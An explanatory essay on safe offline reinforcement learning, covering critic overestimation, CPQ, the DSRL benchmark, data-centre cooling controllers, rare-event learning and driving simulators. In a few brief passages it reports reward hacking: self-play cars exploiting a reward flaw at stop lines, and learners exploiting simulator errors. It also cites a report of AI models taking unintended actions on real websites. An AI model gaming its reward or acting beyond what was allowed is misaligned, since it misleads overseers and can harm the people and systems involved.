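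The mileage reflects a particular way of driving, just as a clean year at a plant reflects its old controller. It combines many versions of the software, although recent versions drove most of the miles. Commenting on an earlier release of the data, analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. To get evidence about deaths sooner, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Developers use the same kind of reconstruction after a takeover, and in both cases the result depends on the simulated behaviour of other people.

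### Why a critic overrates untried actions

A critic's estimates for untried actions have errors in both directions, but the learner selects the errors that flatter an action. The usual training rule moves the estimate for each recorded action towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state in the log and $a'$ is the action the new policy would take there, which the log may not contain. Suppose five fan speeds are untried in $s'$, each with a true value of 10, and the critic estimates their values as 13, 11, 10, 9 and 7. These estimates are right on average, but the policy takes the action with the highest one, so 13 goes into the target and the recorded action that led to $s'$ looks better than it was.

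The same overestimation then happens one step earlier, starting from the inflated value. If each choice adds an error of $\delta$, the total approaches $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 times $\delta$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Online learning corrects the error because the program tries the overrated action and finds that it is worth only 10, but an offline learner never tries it. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) reports that one earlier method failed in all three test environments because of such errors.

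Estimates of danger go wrong in the same way. Safety researchers often record a cost for each step, separate from the reward, to measure how unsafe the step was, and train a second critic to predict future cost. A policy trained to keep cost low will favour the actions whose cost this critic underestimates. A simpler failure occurs when the log contains no violations and only violations carry a cost. Every recorded cost is then zero, so a critic that predicts zero for every action fits the data perfectly, even if one of those actions is switching the fans off.

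### Pessimism

Pessimism means valuing an uncertain action at its plausible worst estimate. One way is to lower the critic's values for actions unlike those in the log. In the example above, a deduction of 4 would reduce the value of the overrated fan speed from 13 to 9. If a speed common in the log is valued at 9.5, the policy now picks that speed instead. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common offline method, does roughly this by lowering the values of actions the new policy is likely to choose and raising those of actions in the data. Other methods penalise the policy for moving away from the logged actions, or never use the critic to evaluate actions outside the log.

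A pessimistic learner can still improve on the old controller by recombining its past actions, unless it is so pessimistic that it only copies them. If the operators used both 80 and 95 per cent fan speed on mild afternoons, and both kept the hall cool, the new policy can choose 80 every time. It may also combine the first half of one good day with the second half of another. These gains depend on variation in the log, so a controller that strictly followed fixed rules leaves little to learn from.

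Pessimism can also treat all unfamiliar actions alike. Setting the fans two points below their usual range and switching them off are both untried, and a learner that only labels actions as familiar or unfamiliar will rule out both. To distinguish them, it needs a measure of unfamiliarity that grows with distance from the logged actions.

### An offline method with a cost limit

Constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ), Xu and colleagues' method, limits the cost that a policy may incur. Xu and colleagues point out a possible conflict in the obvious approach, which is to train a cost critic and require the policy to stay both under the limit and near the data. If half the data come from an unsafe controller, a policy that stays near the data will copy some unsafe actions. Deleting the unsafe half removes the conflict but also removes many of the highest rewards.

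One method treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. Before the main training, a neural network learns to compress and reconstruct the logged actions for each state. An action counts as unfamiliar if the network compresses it into an unusual code. The method then repeats three steps.

1. It trains the cost critic $Q_c$ on the logged costs and at the same time raises its estimates for unfamiliar actions:

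$$\min_{Q_c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_c - \text{target})^2\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar } a}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

   The first term fits the data. The second rewards high cost estimates for unfamiliar actions, and the program adjusts the weight $\alpha$ until they reach about 1.5 times the limit.
2. It trains the reward critic $Q_r$ with a target that counts future reward only if the next action is under the cost limit $l$:

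$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}\big[Q_c(s',a')\le l\big]\,Q_r(s',a')$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Rewards in this setting are never negative, so 0 is the lowest possible value.
3. It shifts the policy towards actions with the highest $Q_r$, again counting the value of any action over the limit as 0.

Suppose the cost limit is 30. A familiar action has an estimated cost of 20 and a reward value of 100. A second familiar action has a cost of 40 and a value of 150. A third action, which the log does not contain, starts with an estimated cost of 10 and a value of 200, so an ordinary learner would choose it. Step 1 raises its estimated cost to 45. The second and third actions are both over the limit, so their values become 0, and the policy chooses the first action, whose value is still 100.

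Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated walking and running robots. The cost was joint torque, since high torque wears out motors, and the limit applied to the total over time, not to each step. The data were 2 million steps, half from a policy that respected the limit and half from one that broke it. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than two methods that combined a standard offline learner with an adjustable cost penalty. Its total cost was sometimes well below the limit because it misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar.

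Almost no real plant has such a log. Without violations in the data, the cost critic can't learn from the logged costs to tell safe actions from unsafe ones, and only the added term in step 1 has any effect. CPQ then reduces to ordinary pessimism, which avoids whatever is unfamiliar.

### How unsafe the benchmark data are

Most comparisons of these methods use a public collection called DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has more than 75,000 recorded runs of 38 simulated tasks, in which robots must avoid hazards or keep to a speed limit, and cars must drive through traffic. DSRL contains far more unsafe behaviour than a plant's logs would.

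The difference comes from how the data were made. The researchers trained policies on each task under a range of cost limits and kept the policies fairly random so that they would explore. They then merged the runs and discarded many of those with similar total reward and cost. This gave rare outcomes a larger share of the data, whereas a working plant produces mostly ordinary days. The tests also allow a total cost of between 10 and 80 per run, depending on the task.

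One baseline copies the behaviour in the whole dataset, so its cost shows roughly how unsafe the data are. Another copies only the runs that met the limit. The table gives average cost as a multiple of the limit, so anything above 1 is a failure. The reward, in brackets, is scaled so that 0 is the worst run recorded for the task and 1 is the best.

| Method | Robots in Safety-Gymnasium | Robots in Bullet-Safety-Gym | Driving in MetaDrive |
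|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every run | 3.03 (0.46) | 3.36 (0.64) | 2.06 (0.42) |
| Copy only safe runs | 0.75 (0.34) | 0.82 (0.52) | 0.58 (0.18) |
| Sequence model (CDT) | 1.06 (0.54) | 1.04 (0.68) | 0.80 (0.42) |
| CPQ | 2.79 (0.27) | 1.12 (0.33) | 0.06 (−0.06) |

A policy that imitates these data incurs two to three times the permitted cost, whereas one that imitated the logs of a cautiously run plant would stay within its limits. An exact comparison would need a count of violations from a real plant, but that plant's logs would almost certainly contain fewer than these data do.

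DSRL's filters can simulate data from an over-cautious or reckless controller by deleting part of each dataset, but neither variant the researchers tested removes all the high-cost runs. On a log with no unsafe runs, the two copying methods would be identical, and both would reproduce the old controller.

CPQ did poorly on this wider test. On a task where a simulated car has to press buttons, its cost was 12.5 times the limit. On the driving tasks it had almost no cost but earned less reward than the worst recorded run, so the car probably hardly moved. Liu and colleagues attribute these results to errors in the cost critic. A small error in a value rarely matters much in ordinary offline learning, but under a cost limit the estimate determines whether an action is allowed. A slight underestimate lets the policy take a dangerous action, and a slight overestimate makes it give up a useful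 one.

Later methods have improved on these scores. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a sequence model on the recorded runs and use reward and cost critics to steer it towards high reward at low cost. They report better results than strong earlier methods across the 38 tasks. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also runs all its experiments on DSRL. Higher scores there show that a method can separate safe from unsafe behaviour when it has plenty of both, which is easier than learning from a plant's logs, where unsafe actions are rare.

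### A controller trained only on logs

Two of CPQ's three inventors, Xianyuan Zhan and Xiangyu Zhu, later led the work on the commercial data centre in China. They did not use a cost limit there. Safety enters through the reward, which includes a penalty for each temperature sensor in the cold aisles:

$$\ln\big(1+e^{\,T-25}\big)$$

With the temperature $T$ in degrees, the penalty is about 0.13 at 23°C, 0.69 at the 25°C limit and 2.13 at 27°C. It rises smoothly, so even in a log that never reaches the limit, it is higher after actions that bring the hall closer to it. A cost that counted only violations would be zero throughout such a log. However, the designers have to decide how to weigh a degree of temperature against energy use. On a small test installation, Zhan and colleagues multiplied the weight on this penalty by 5 and by 10. The temperature stayed under the limit each time, and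 energy use changed little.

The logs were short and narrow for a problem of this size. One server room supplied about 180,000 records from 20 months, and the other supplied about 140,000 from 15 months. Each record had more than 100 measurements and settings. Standard offline benchmarks often provide a million records for much simpler tasks. To compensate, the researchers built some physics into the learner.

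They first trained a model of how heat moves through the room, in which each sensor is linked to its neighbours and to the cooling units near it. The model predicts the change from one reading to the next and also the reverse change, from the later reading back to the earlier one. Training penalises it when the two predictions disagree. The critic then learned from the model's compressed description of the room instead of the raw readings. Finally, the policy $\pi$ learned to maximise

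$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2 - \ell_{\text{sym}}$$

The first term is the critic's estimate, weighted by $\lambda$. The second penalizes moving away from the logged action $a$, the usual form of pessimism. The third, $\ell_{\text{sym}}$, adds a large penalty when the physics model's forward and reverse predictions disagree about the proposed action. On the small installation, a version without the consistency terms saved much less energy.

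The data centre's operator let the new controller run 4 of the cooling units in each room at first, then 6, then all 10 or 11. The researchers chose which policy to deploy by estimating its performance from the logs and inspecting its proposed actions before any took effect. The system averaged each new action with the previous four so that the settings would not change abruptly.

Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the researchers recorded no violation of the temperature limit, and the cooling units used 14 to 21 per cent less energy per kilowatt-hour the servers consumed. When the new controller ran every unit, the first room's cooling units drew about 20 kilowatts instead of 25, and the second's drew about 30 instead of 37. Their fans generally ran slower and their water valves opened slightly wider.

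The saving covers only the units inside the server rooms, but wider valves can increase the load on the chillers and pumps elsewhere in the building. BCOOLER's figures had the opposite gap because they left out the fans. Zhan and colleagues checked for this extra load around two of the switches to the new controller and found that the pumps' speed and the temperature of the incoming water stayed steady, but they did not check the chillers' electricity use. The two controllers also ran in separate periods, sometimes months apart, whereas BCOOLER and its predecessor alternated by day. The researchers chose periods with similar server loads, which removes the most obvious difference between the periods.

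The clean record is good news, but 2,000 hours is less than three months. By the same calculation as for the clean year, it is compatible with up to about 13 violations a year. The number of units under the new controller also varied during those hours, from a few to all of them, so there is even less evidence about full control. The old controllers had no violations in their two-week comparison either, so the record shows that the new one did not do visibly worse, but not that it is safer.

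The researchers ran a harder test on the small installation, which had 22 servers and one cooling unit, because a failure there was acceptable. They lowered the limit to 22°C and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. CQL, the pessimistic method described above, used little energy but let the cold aisle exceed the limit part of the time, as did an older learning method designed for data centres. Zhan and colleagues' controller stayed under the limit at all three loads. CQL is pessimistic about reward in general and has no separate estimate of danger, so its failure suggests that caution towards unfamiliar actions is not enough to keep a room cool.

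## Why rare violations teach a learner so little

Suppose a log contains three single readings above the limit in a year of five-minute records. Neural networks usually train on small random batches of data. A batch of 1,000 records has about a 3 per cent chance of including one of those readings, so about 97 per cent of training updates use only records without a violation. The program can replay the log many times, but it still has only three violations to learn from, and all three may have had the same cause.

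### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng call this problem the curse of rarity and describe it mathematically. To improve a neural network, the training program takes a batch of samples and calculates, for each one, how a small change in each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would raise or lower the objective. It averages these contributions to estimate the gradient, then uses the estimate to adjust the parameters. If the objective is to avoid crashes, a sample of uneventful driving contributes almost nothing except noise.

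Take a single parameter and let $X$ be one sample's contribution to its gradient. Divide the samples into ordinary ones and critical ones, and let $\rho$ be the fraction that are critical. Liu and Feng compare two estimates from the same $n$ samples:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i \qquad\qquad \hat\mu_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i\,\mathbb{1}_B(i)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_B(i)$ is 1 if sample $i$ is critical and 0 otherwise, so the second estimate replaces every ordinary contribution with zero. If the ordinary contributions average out to zero, as the theorem requires, both estimates are correct on average, and the second's variance (its spread around the true value) is no larger than the first's.

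To say how much larger the first variance is, Liu and Feng add an independence assumption: the squared size of a contribution does not depend on whether the sample is critical. In symbols, $\mathbb{E}[X^2\,\mathbb{1}_B] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]$. It follows that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_{\text{all}}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_{\text{crit}})$$

The proof takes one line. If $\mu$ is the true gradient, the variance of a single sample in the second estimate is

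$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mu^2 \;\le\; \rho\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mu^2\big)$$

and the last bracket is the variance of a single sample in the first estimate.

So if one sample in 10,000 is critical, the ordinary samples make the variance at least 10,000 times as large and the typical error at least 100 times as large. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in the event's rarity, which they define as the exponent $r$ in $\rho = 10^{-r}$. The variance is inversely proportional to the frequency $\rho$ itself.

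### How far the assumptions hold

The independence assumption is most plausible at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random, so its response to an imminent crash is as arbitrary as its response to an empty road. Liu and Feng defend the assumption mainly for this early stage and say that learning therefore struggles from the beginning.

Later in training, a network that handles ordinary driving well will probably produce small contributions from ordinary samples and large ones from critical samples. If one sample in 10,000 is critical and its contribution is typically $k$ times as large as an ordinary one, the variance ratio is about $1 + 10{,}000/k^2$. That is about 10,000 when $k$ is 1, about 100 when $k$ is 10, and only 2 when $k$ is 100. When $k$ is 100, the critical samples already dominate the average, so discarding the others achieves little.

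The zero-average condition suits an objective that consists only of the crash rate. A cooling controller must also save energy, and it learns how much energy the fans use from ordinary records, so setting those records' contributions to zero would discard that information. Liu and Feng accept an approximate version, in which ordinary contributions have a far smaller average than critical ones, but energy saving does not meet that condition either. A learner that records safety cost separately from reward could discard ordinary records when learning the cost and still use them to learn the reward.

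Even with perfectly chosen samples, the learner sees few critical ones. If each critical sample contributes a similar amount, the relative error of $\hat\mu_{\text{crit}}$ is about $1/\sqrt{n\rho}$. With 10,000 samples and one expected critical event, the error is about as large as the quantity being estimated. Reducing it to 10 per cent takes about 100 critical events, or a million samples at this frequency.

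### How large a penalty has to be

An obvious response is to increase the penalty for accidents. Suppose a car can take a shortcut on each trip that gains 1 point of reward and causes an accident with probability 1 in 10,000. With a penalty of 1,000 per accident, the shortcut still gains $1 - 1{,}000/10{,}000 = 0.9$ points on average, so a learner that maximises reward will take it every time. The shortcut loses points on average only if the penalty exceeds 10,000.

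A penalty of that size makes the results very noisy. The sampled penalty is zero on almost every trip and 10,000 on a rare one, which gives it a standard deviation of

$$r\sqrt{p(1-p)} \approx 10{,}000 \times \sqrt{0.0001} = 100$$

where $r$ is the penalty and $p$ the chance of an accident. Averaging over $N$ trips divides this by $\sqrt{N}$, so the car needs about 10,000 trips before the noise falls to 1, the size of the gain. It will have one accident on average in that time. There is also a 37 per cent chance that it has none, and then its data show the shortcut as pure profit.

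Raising the penalty further helps only up to a point. At 20,000, the shortcut loses 1 point per trip on average, but the standard deviation is 200, so it takes 40,000 trips for the noise in the average to fall to the size of the loss. At 100,000, the loss is 9 points and the standard deviation is 1,000, so it takes about 12,300 trips. No penalty brings the number of trips below 10,000, because the car still has to have an accident to learn from it.

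In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) proved that the reward becomes noisier as the accidents to be prevented become rarer. They consider a car that learns to overtake, with a reward between −1 and 1 for each accident-free attempt and $-r$ for an accident. To keep accidents rarer than $p$, the penalty must be much larger than $1/p$, and the variance of the reward then grows roughly as $pr^2$. With their illustrative target of one accident in a billion attempts, the penalty has to be far more than a billion. They argue that subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual return that is commonly used to reduce noise, does not help here because estimating it means averaging the same rare, enormous penalties.

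Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that safety should not depend on the reward. In their design, the learner chooses a desired speed, a position on the road and which cars to let pass, and a conventional planner turns these choices into a path that respects hard limits. They ran it on a difficult merge in a simulator, using proprietary software, and present the result as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

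Their calculation applies to a learner that learns about danger only from accidents. A signal that rises before an accident lets it learn from every trip, much as Zhan and colleagues' temperature penalty does at temperatures below the limit. In *DriveVLM-RL*, the car receives a score between 0 and 1 at each step, computed with the help of a model that interprets images and text, and a large negative reward if it collides. The car learned to drive safely in simulation even when the researchers set the collision penalty to zero. The designer of such a score has to anticipate the hazards, because any hazard the score misses will look safe to the car until it collides.

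Some robots get even less information, only whether a run ended in failure. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes a bias in critics that learn which future situations tend to follow an action. A run that ends in a fall has no later situations to record. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a wide path or a narrow ledge, and it falls off the ledge half the time. A critic that learns only the relative frequency of the futures it observes can rate the two routes equally, because every future recorded after the ledge comes from a run in which the robot stayed on. When the researchers corrected the estimates for the chance of survival, robots in simulated walking and navigation tasks survived more often and reached more goals. The correction applies only when failure ends the run, so it would not cover a server hall that overheats and keeps operating.

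### Forgetting danger

A learner that avoids accidents stops collecting data about them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in a deep Q-network, a neural network that scores each available action, paired with a policy that usually takes the highest-scoring one. The network trains on a store of past experience. Safe new steps eventually replace the records of accidents if the store is limited in size, and reduce them to a negligible share if it keeps everything. Almost nothing then corrects the network's estimates for dangerous situations, and they drift as it continues to train on other data.

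Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to show this. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to the position. A player who goes past the top falls off, and the game ends. The best strategy is to go right below some threshold and left above it. The network quickly learned a good policy and avoided the edge, but with further training it switched to always moving right and fell off again. In a standard test, balancing a pole on a cart, the network kept dropping the pole and settled at a steady failure rate.

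Their remedy adds a second network, the fear model, which predicts the chance of a catastrophe within the next few steps. The program stores the states that came shortly before each catastrophe in a separate buffer and never deletes them. The fear model trains on equal numbers of these danger states and safe states, so the rarity of catastrophes no longer matters to it. The critic's training target then becomes

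$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $F(s')$ is the predicted chance of catastrophe from the next state and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. In the hill game, every learner with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

A separate model that predicts danger seems to matter more than extra training on stored catastrophes. When Lipton and colleagues trained the ordinary network more often on those catastrophes, without the separate model, it did no better than before. On the pole task, a model that predicted danger only five steps ahead often failed because by then it was too late to recover. Predicting 20 steps ahead worked better. In the video game Seaquest, the learner with a fear model scored more points but lost lives about as often as the one without.

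Lipton and colleagues also prove that the fear penalty lowers average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ per step if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states. In the hill game $\lambda$ was 40, so if the best policy spent 1 per cent of its time near the edge, the penalty could lower average reward by up to 0.4 per step. The guarantee is therefore weak for equipment that runs most efficiently close to its limit.

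The method needs catastrophes to fill the danger buffer. These do no real damage in a computer game, but they would in a cooling plant. A plant operator can still copy the idea of keeping dangerous events in a separate, permanent store. Without one, a plant that retrains its controller on the latest six months of data will have lost a record of overheating in March by October.

### Training on critical moments

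Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used the curse-of-rarity theorem to design the training method in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the traffic around a self-driving car to make the car crash, so that tests would find its weaknesses sooner. Dense reinforcement learning removes the steps at which no available action would noticeably change the chance of a crash, and joins the remaining steps as if they were consecutive.

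In one experiment on a simulated highway, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car, each with 33 possible moves every tenth of a second. It earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. The method trained the network only on the critical steps, discarding 80.5 per cent of the runs completely and 99.3 per cent of all steps. Under the independence assumption, this reduces the variance by a factor of about 140. The network learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical learner that trained on every step made no progress.

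When other vehicles drive aggressively in the test, the car crashes far more often than it would on a real road, so Feng and colleagues weighted each crash by how likely the other vehicles' moves were in ordinary traffic compared with the test. If an aggressive cut-in is 1,000 times as common in the test, a crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 test runs, compared with about 1.6 of every 10 million runs in simulated ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test. Measuring the crash rate to within 30 per cent took about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million.

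Feng and colleagues then tested a real car on two tracks among virtual vehicles, which appeared in its camera view. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, whereas testing in ordinary traffic would have taken more than 20 million on each. They simplified the traffic model for these tests.

When the researchers collected training data with the traffic's latest policy, the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate, because a policy that never tries a dangerous move cannot learn that the move causes crashes. They therefore collected the data with a fixed policy that made an aggressive move 1 per cent of the time.

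The result concerns testing, and Feng and colleagues left training the car itself on critical moments for future study. They also relied on a model that estimates the chance of a crash within about a second to choose the critical steps. A server hall may take half an hour to overheat, so the critical step might be a change of fan speed long before the temperature looks dangerous. A filter with a short horizon would remove that step.

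### Learning from near misses

A learner that trains only on crashes sees how crashes happen but not how to prevent them. Liu and Feng argue that the critical data for training a car must include near misses, in which the car avoided the crash, since the gradient depends on both the penalties and the successes. They also point out that only part of a crash recording is critical, because the minutes before another vehicle does something dangerous may contain nothing useful for learning to avoid the crash.

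Near misses are more common than crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on crash prediction, cites SHRP 2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. The study captured thousands of near-crashes, but the paper puts the number of crashes at only hundreds in one place and at 1,000 to 2,000, mostly minor, in another. Li and colleagues propose adding events to the training data when a model estimates that the chance of a crash is above some threshold. They argue that this reduces the variance of the estimates without requiring more crashes.

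But the model has to estimate how close each event came to a crash. A common measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Li and colleagues report that many events below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that researchers agree on what counts as dangerous only when the value is very low. They consider such measures reliable for ranking events by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. Statisticians can extrapolate from near misses to crashes by assuming a shape for the extreme end of the distribution, but this assumption is hard to check because few crashes are available.

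The imagined server hall has the same difficulty. If its fallback controller steps in a dozen times a year at 26°C, a year's log contains a dozen recordings of the air heating up but no violations. To use those recordings, someone has to estimate how high the temperature would have risen without the fallback. That estimate is fairly reliable if the air was warming steadily by a degree every ten minutes, but doubtful if the warming was already slowing.

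How the learner uses the records also matters. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) proposes that a robot copy actions only from successful runs and use records of collisions to lower the critic's estimates for unsafe situations. Otherwise, a learner that stays close to all its data, as pessimistic offline methods do, would copy the actions that led to the collisions.

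Researchers can also produce near misses on purpose. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an expert takes control of a car when the estimated risk rises, and the record of the intervention becomes training data. In one simulated test, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction, a situation absent from the car's training. The ordinary learner collided in its first encounters and later stopped improving, while the learner with expert interventions kept improving and maintained a longer time to collision. This method works only if the risk estimate rises early enough for the expert to act, including in situations that nobody anticipated.

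### Predicting which situations are critical

Most of these methods need to recognise a critical situation in advance, and rarity makes that hard too. Suppose one state in 10,000 is critical, and a predictor catches 99 per cent of the critical states while raising a false alarm for 1 per cent of the safe ones. Among a million states, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags about 10,000, so about 99 per cent of its alarms are false, and a car that braked at every alarm would itself be dangerous. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

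Liu and Feng say that standard remedies for unbalanced data, such as giving rare cases more weight, usually cope with ratios below 1,000 to 1, whereas the ratios in safety-critical driving perception often exceed a million to 1. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, tackled ratios above 10,000 to 1 by reducing the imbalance in steps:

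1. A network learns to score critical states above safe ones, and the program discards the states that are obviously safe. It sets the threshold low enough to keep most of the critical ones.
2. A larger network learns to classify the states that remain. One half of it trains on balanced samples and the other half on random ones, so that it learns the features of both groups.
3. Dense reinforcement learning fine-tunes the last layers, using only the runs that ended in a critical event.

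Bai and colleagues report better results than traditional methods on two standard toy problems, simulations of landing a rocket and walking on two legs. The rocket's state at one moment consists of 11 numbers, while describing traffic takes many more. The method also needs labelled examples of critical events before it can start. The researchers collected these by running a trained controller until it had failed often enough.

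*ScenePilot* (2026) avoids the shortage of unsafe examples by making hazards common. It trains one program to create dangerous encounters in a driving simulator while a second learns to predict risk from them, over 400,000 steps in eight kinds of situation. The predictor sees hazards far more often than a car on the road would, so its scores probably overstate the chance of a crash in normal traffic. This does little harm if the scores only rank situations, but it would matter if a controller used them as probabilities.

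### Making danger in a simulator

In a simulator, engineers can overheat a hall or crash a car thousands of times, so violations no longer have to be rare. How much these simulated violations teach the learner about real ones depends on whether both happen for the same reasons.

Li and colleagues warn that detailed simulators reproduce everyday traffic well but miss the combinations that cause severe crashes, because their designers usually vary each condition independently. If slippery roads, late braking and poor visibility each occur on 1 drive in 100, a simulator that treats them as unrelated will combine all three on one drive in a million. If heavy rain brings them together on one real drive in a thousand, the simulator understates how often they coincide by a factor of a thousand, and counting simulated kilometres won't reveal the error.

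*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes one response, CrashSim, which looks up real crash records that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles. The paper considers existing methods for generating dangerous traffic biased in how the vehicles move and in which situations arise. Waymo instead uses a model that generates camera images and laser measurements of scenes such as a tornado, a flooded street or a raging fire. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the company says that most simulators in the industry learn only from a firm's own driving data, which limits them to what its cars have experienced, while Waymo's builds on a model that first learned from a large and varied collection of videos. The generated data address how a rare scene would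 look to the car's sensors, but not how often it occurs.

The variety of simulated roads has a large effect. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), cars learned by driving among copies of themselves. When the other cars in the test followed a standard rule-based driving model, the rate of collisions that were the learner's fault fell as the number of training maps rose:

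| Training maps | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% |
| 100 | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% |

Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving to the training on 100 maps cut the collision rate to 16.8 per cent. Adding three hours cut it only to 21.8 per cent, so more human data did not automatically help. The rate levelled off after 10,000 maps, which suggests that more maps of the same kind would not remove the remaining collisions.

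Cars that learn among copies of themselves can also learn habits that depend on those copies. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes training cars on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia, with the aim of eventually driving there. In other simulators, the cars ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They also crossed intersections without collisions in the researchers' constructed scenarios and almost always turned from the correct lane. The failures arose in transfer between simulators, and real traffic adds drivers who behave unlike any of the simulated cars.

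### Simulated data centres

Meta trained its cooling policy in a simulator because a policy that learned directly on the plant could breach service requirements or overheat the servers. The company also expects simulated training to make the controller more reliable in unusual events and quicker to install in new buildings. Since 2021 the trained policy has set the airflow in one pilot region. Over about two years it cut supply-fan energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average, and Meta says that temperatures never left the permitted range. The range is wide, 65 to 85°F (18 to 30°C), and the policy controls only one setting, so the pilot is a mild test of how well the simulator represents dangerous conditions.

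A learner also tends to find a simulator's mistakes, just as it favours actions that a critic overrates. Suppose several low fan speeds would each bring the imagined hall to 27.3°C, just over its limit, but the simulator's predictions for them range from 26.8 to 27.8°C. A learner that saves energy while keeping the predicted temperature within the limit will reject the speeds with high predictions and choose one with a low prediction, and the real hall will overheat. Keeping the simulated hall at least half a degree below the limit would prevent this, but engineers need to know how large the errors are to choose that margin. Tests like Meta's storm comparison measure the errors only on settings that the plant has already used.

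Engineers can reduce the errors with a digital twin, a simulator of one installation that they keep in step with the real one. Feng and colleagues built digital twins of their two test tracks and exchanged positions between the real car and the virtual traffic with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. A plant's twin could follow slow changes such as clogging pipes, which a simulator built once from the design drawings would miss. But the live readings come from ordinary operation, so they correct the twin mainly for conditions the plant already runs in. On a small test rig like the one LC-Opt proposes, engineers can deliberately overheat the equipment and compare a real violation with the predicted one.

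### Trials that only log decisions

Engineers can use shadow mode to check a new controller's decisions and to find rare data, but not to learn what those decisions would have caused. Liu and Feng mention a proposal by Tesla to compare what a human driver did with what the software would have done, and to treat disagreements as possible rare events. The published literature gives no details of how well this works. A disagreement is easy to detect without an accident, but it may only mean that the driver was in a hurry.

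A plant operator can also count how often the new controller proposed a setting beyond an action limit, which requires no prediction.

Containing a trial is a separate problem for AI agents that act through the internet. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including during tests.

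Shadow mode also hides errors that build up. The old controller still runs the plant, so the new one always decides from a familiar state, however poor its last decision was. Suppose the new controller would run the fans slightly too slowly, letting the hall warm by a tenth of a degree every five minutes. In a month of logged trials, each proposal would look harmless because it differed only slightly from the old controller's. In real control, the hall could be a full degree warmer within an hour, and the controller would be choosing fan speeds at temperatures that the logs hardly cover.

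## Safety limits that nobody wrote down

A learner can count violations only of limits that somebody has given it. The imagined server hall has one such limit, 27°C. Suppose the hall also has backup batteries in one corner, with no temperature sensor nearby. The batteries wear out early in warm air, but the operators have always left that corner's cooling unit running, so the batteries have stayed cool and nobody has written a rule about them. Researchers call the need to keep them cool an implicit constraint, meaning a limit that people respect without having stated it.

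### Why limits stay unwritten

In the battery corner, people keep to a safety limit out of habit. A fixed controller can also enforce a limit that nobody documented. An engineer may once have set a minimum speed for the corner unit's fan to protect the batteries. Years later the setting is still in the software, but the engineer has left and nobody remembers the reason. BCOOLER's developers started without a list of limits and had to work out their 83 with the help of the people who ran the buildings.

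Some limits seem too obvious to mention. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking a friend to make toast in your kitchen. You would be surprised if the friend broke some plates, but you would not think to forbid it. A kitchen robot's owner can easily forget to forbid breaking plates for the same reason, and would also struggle to express the rule mathematically.

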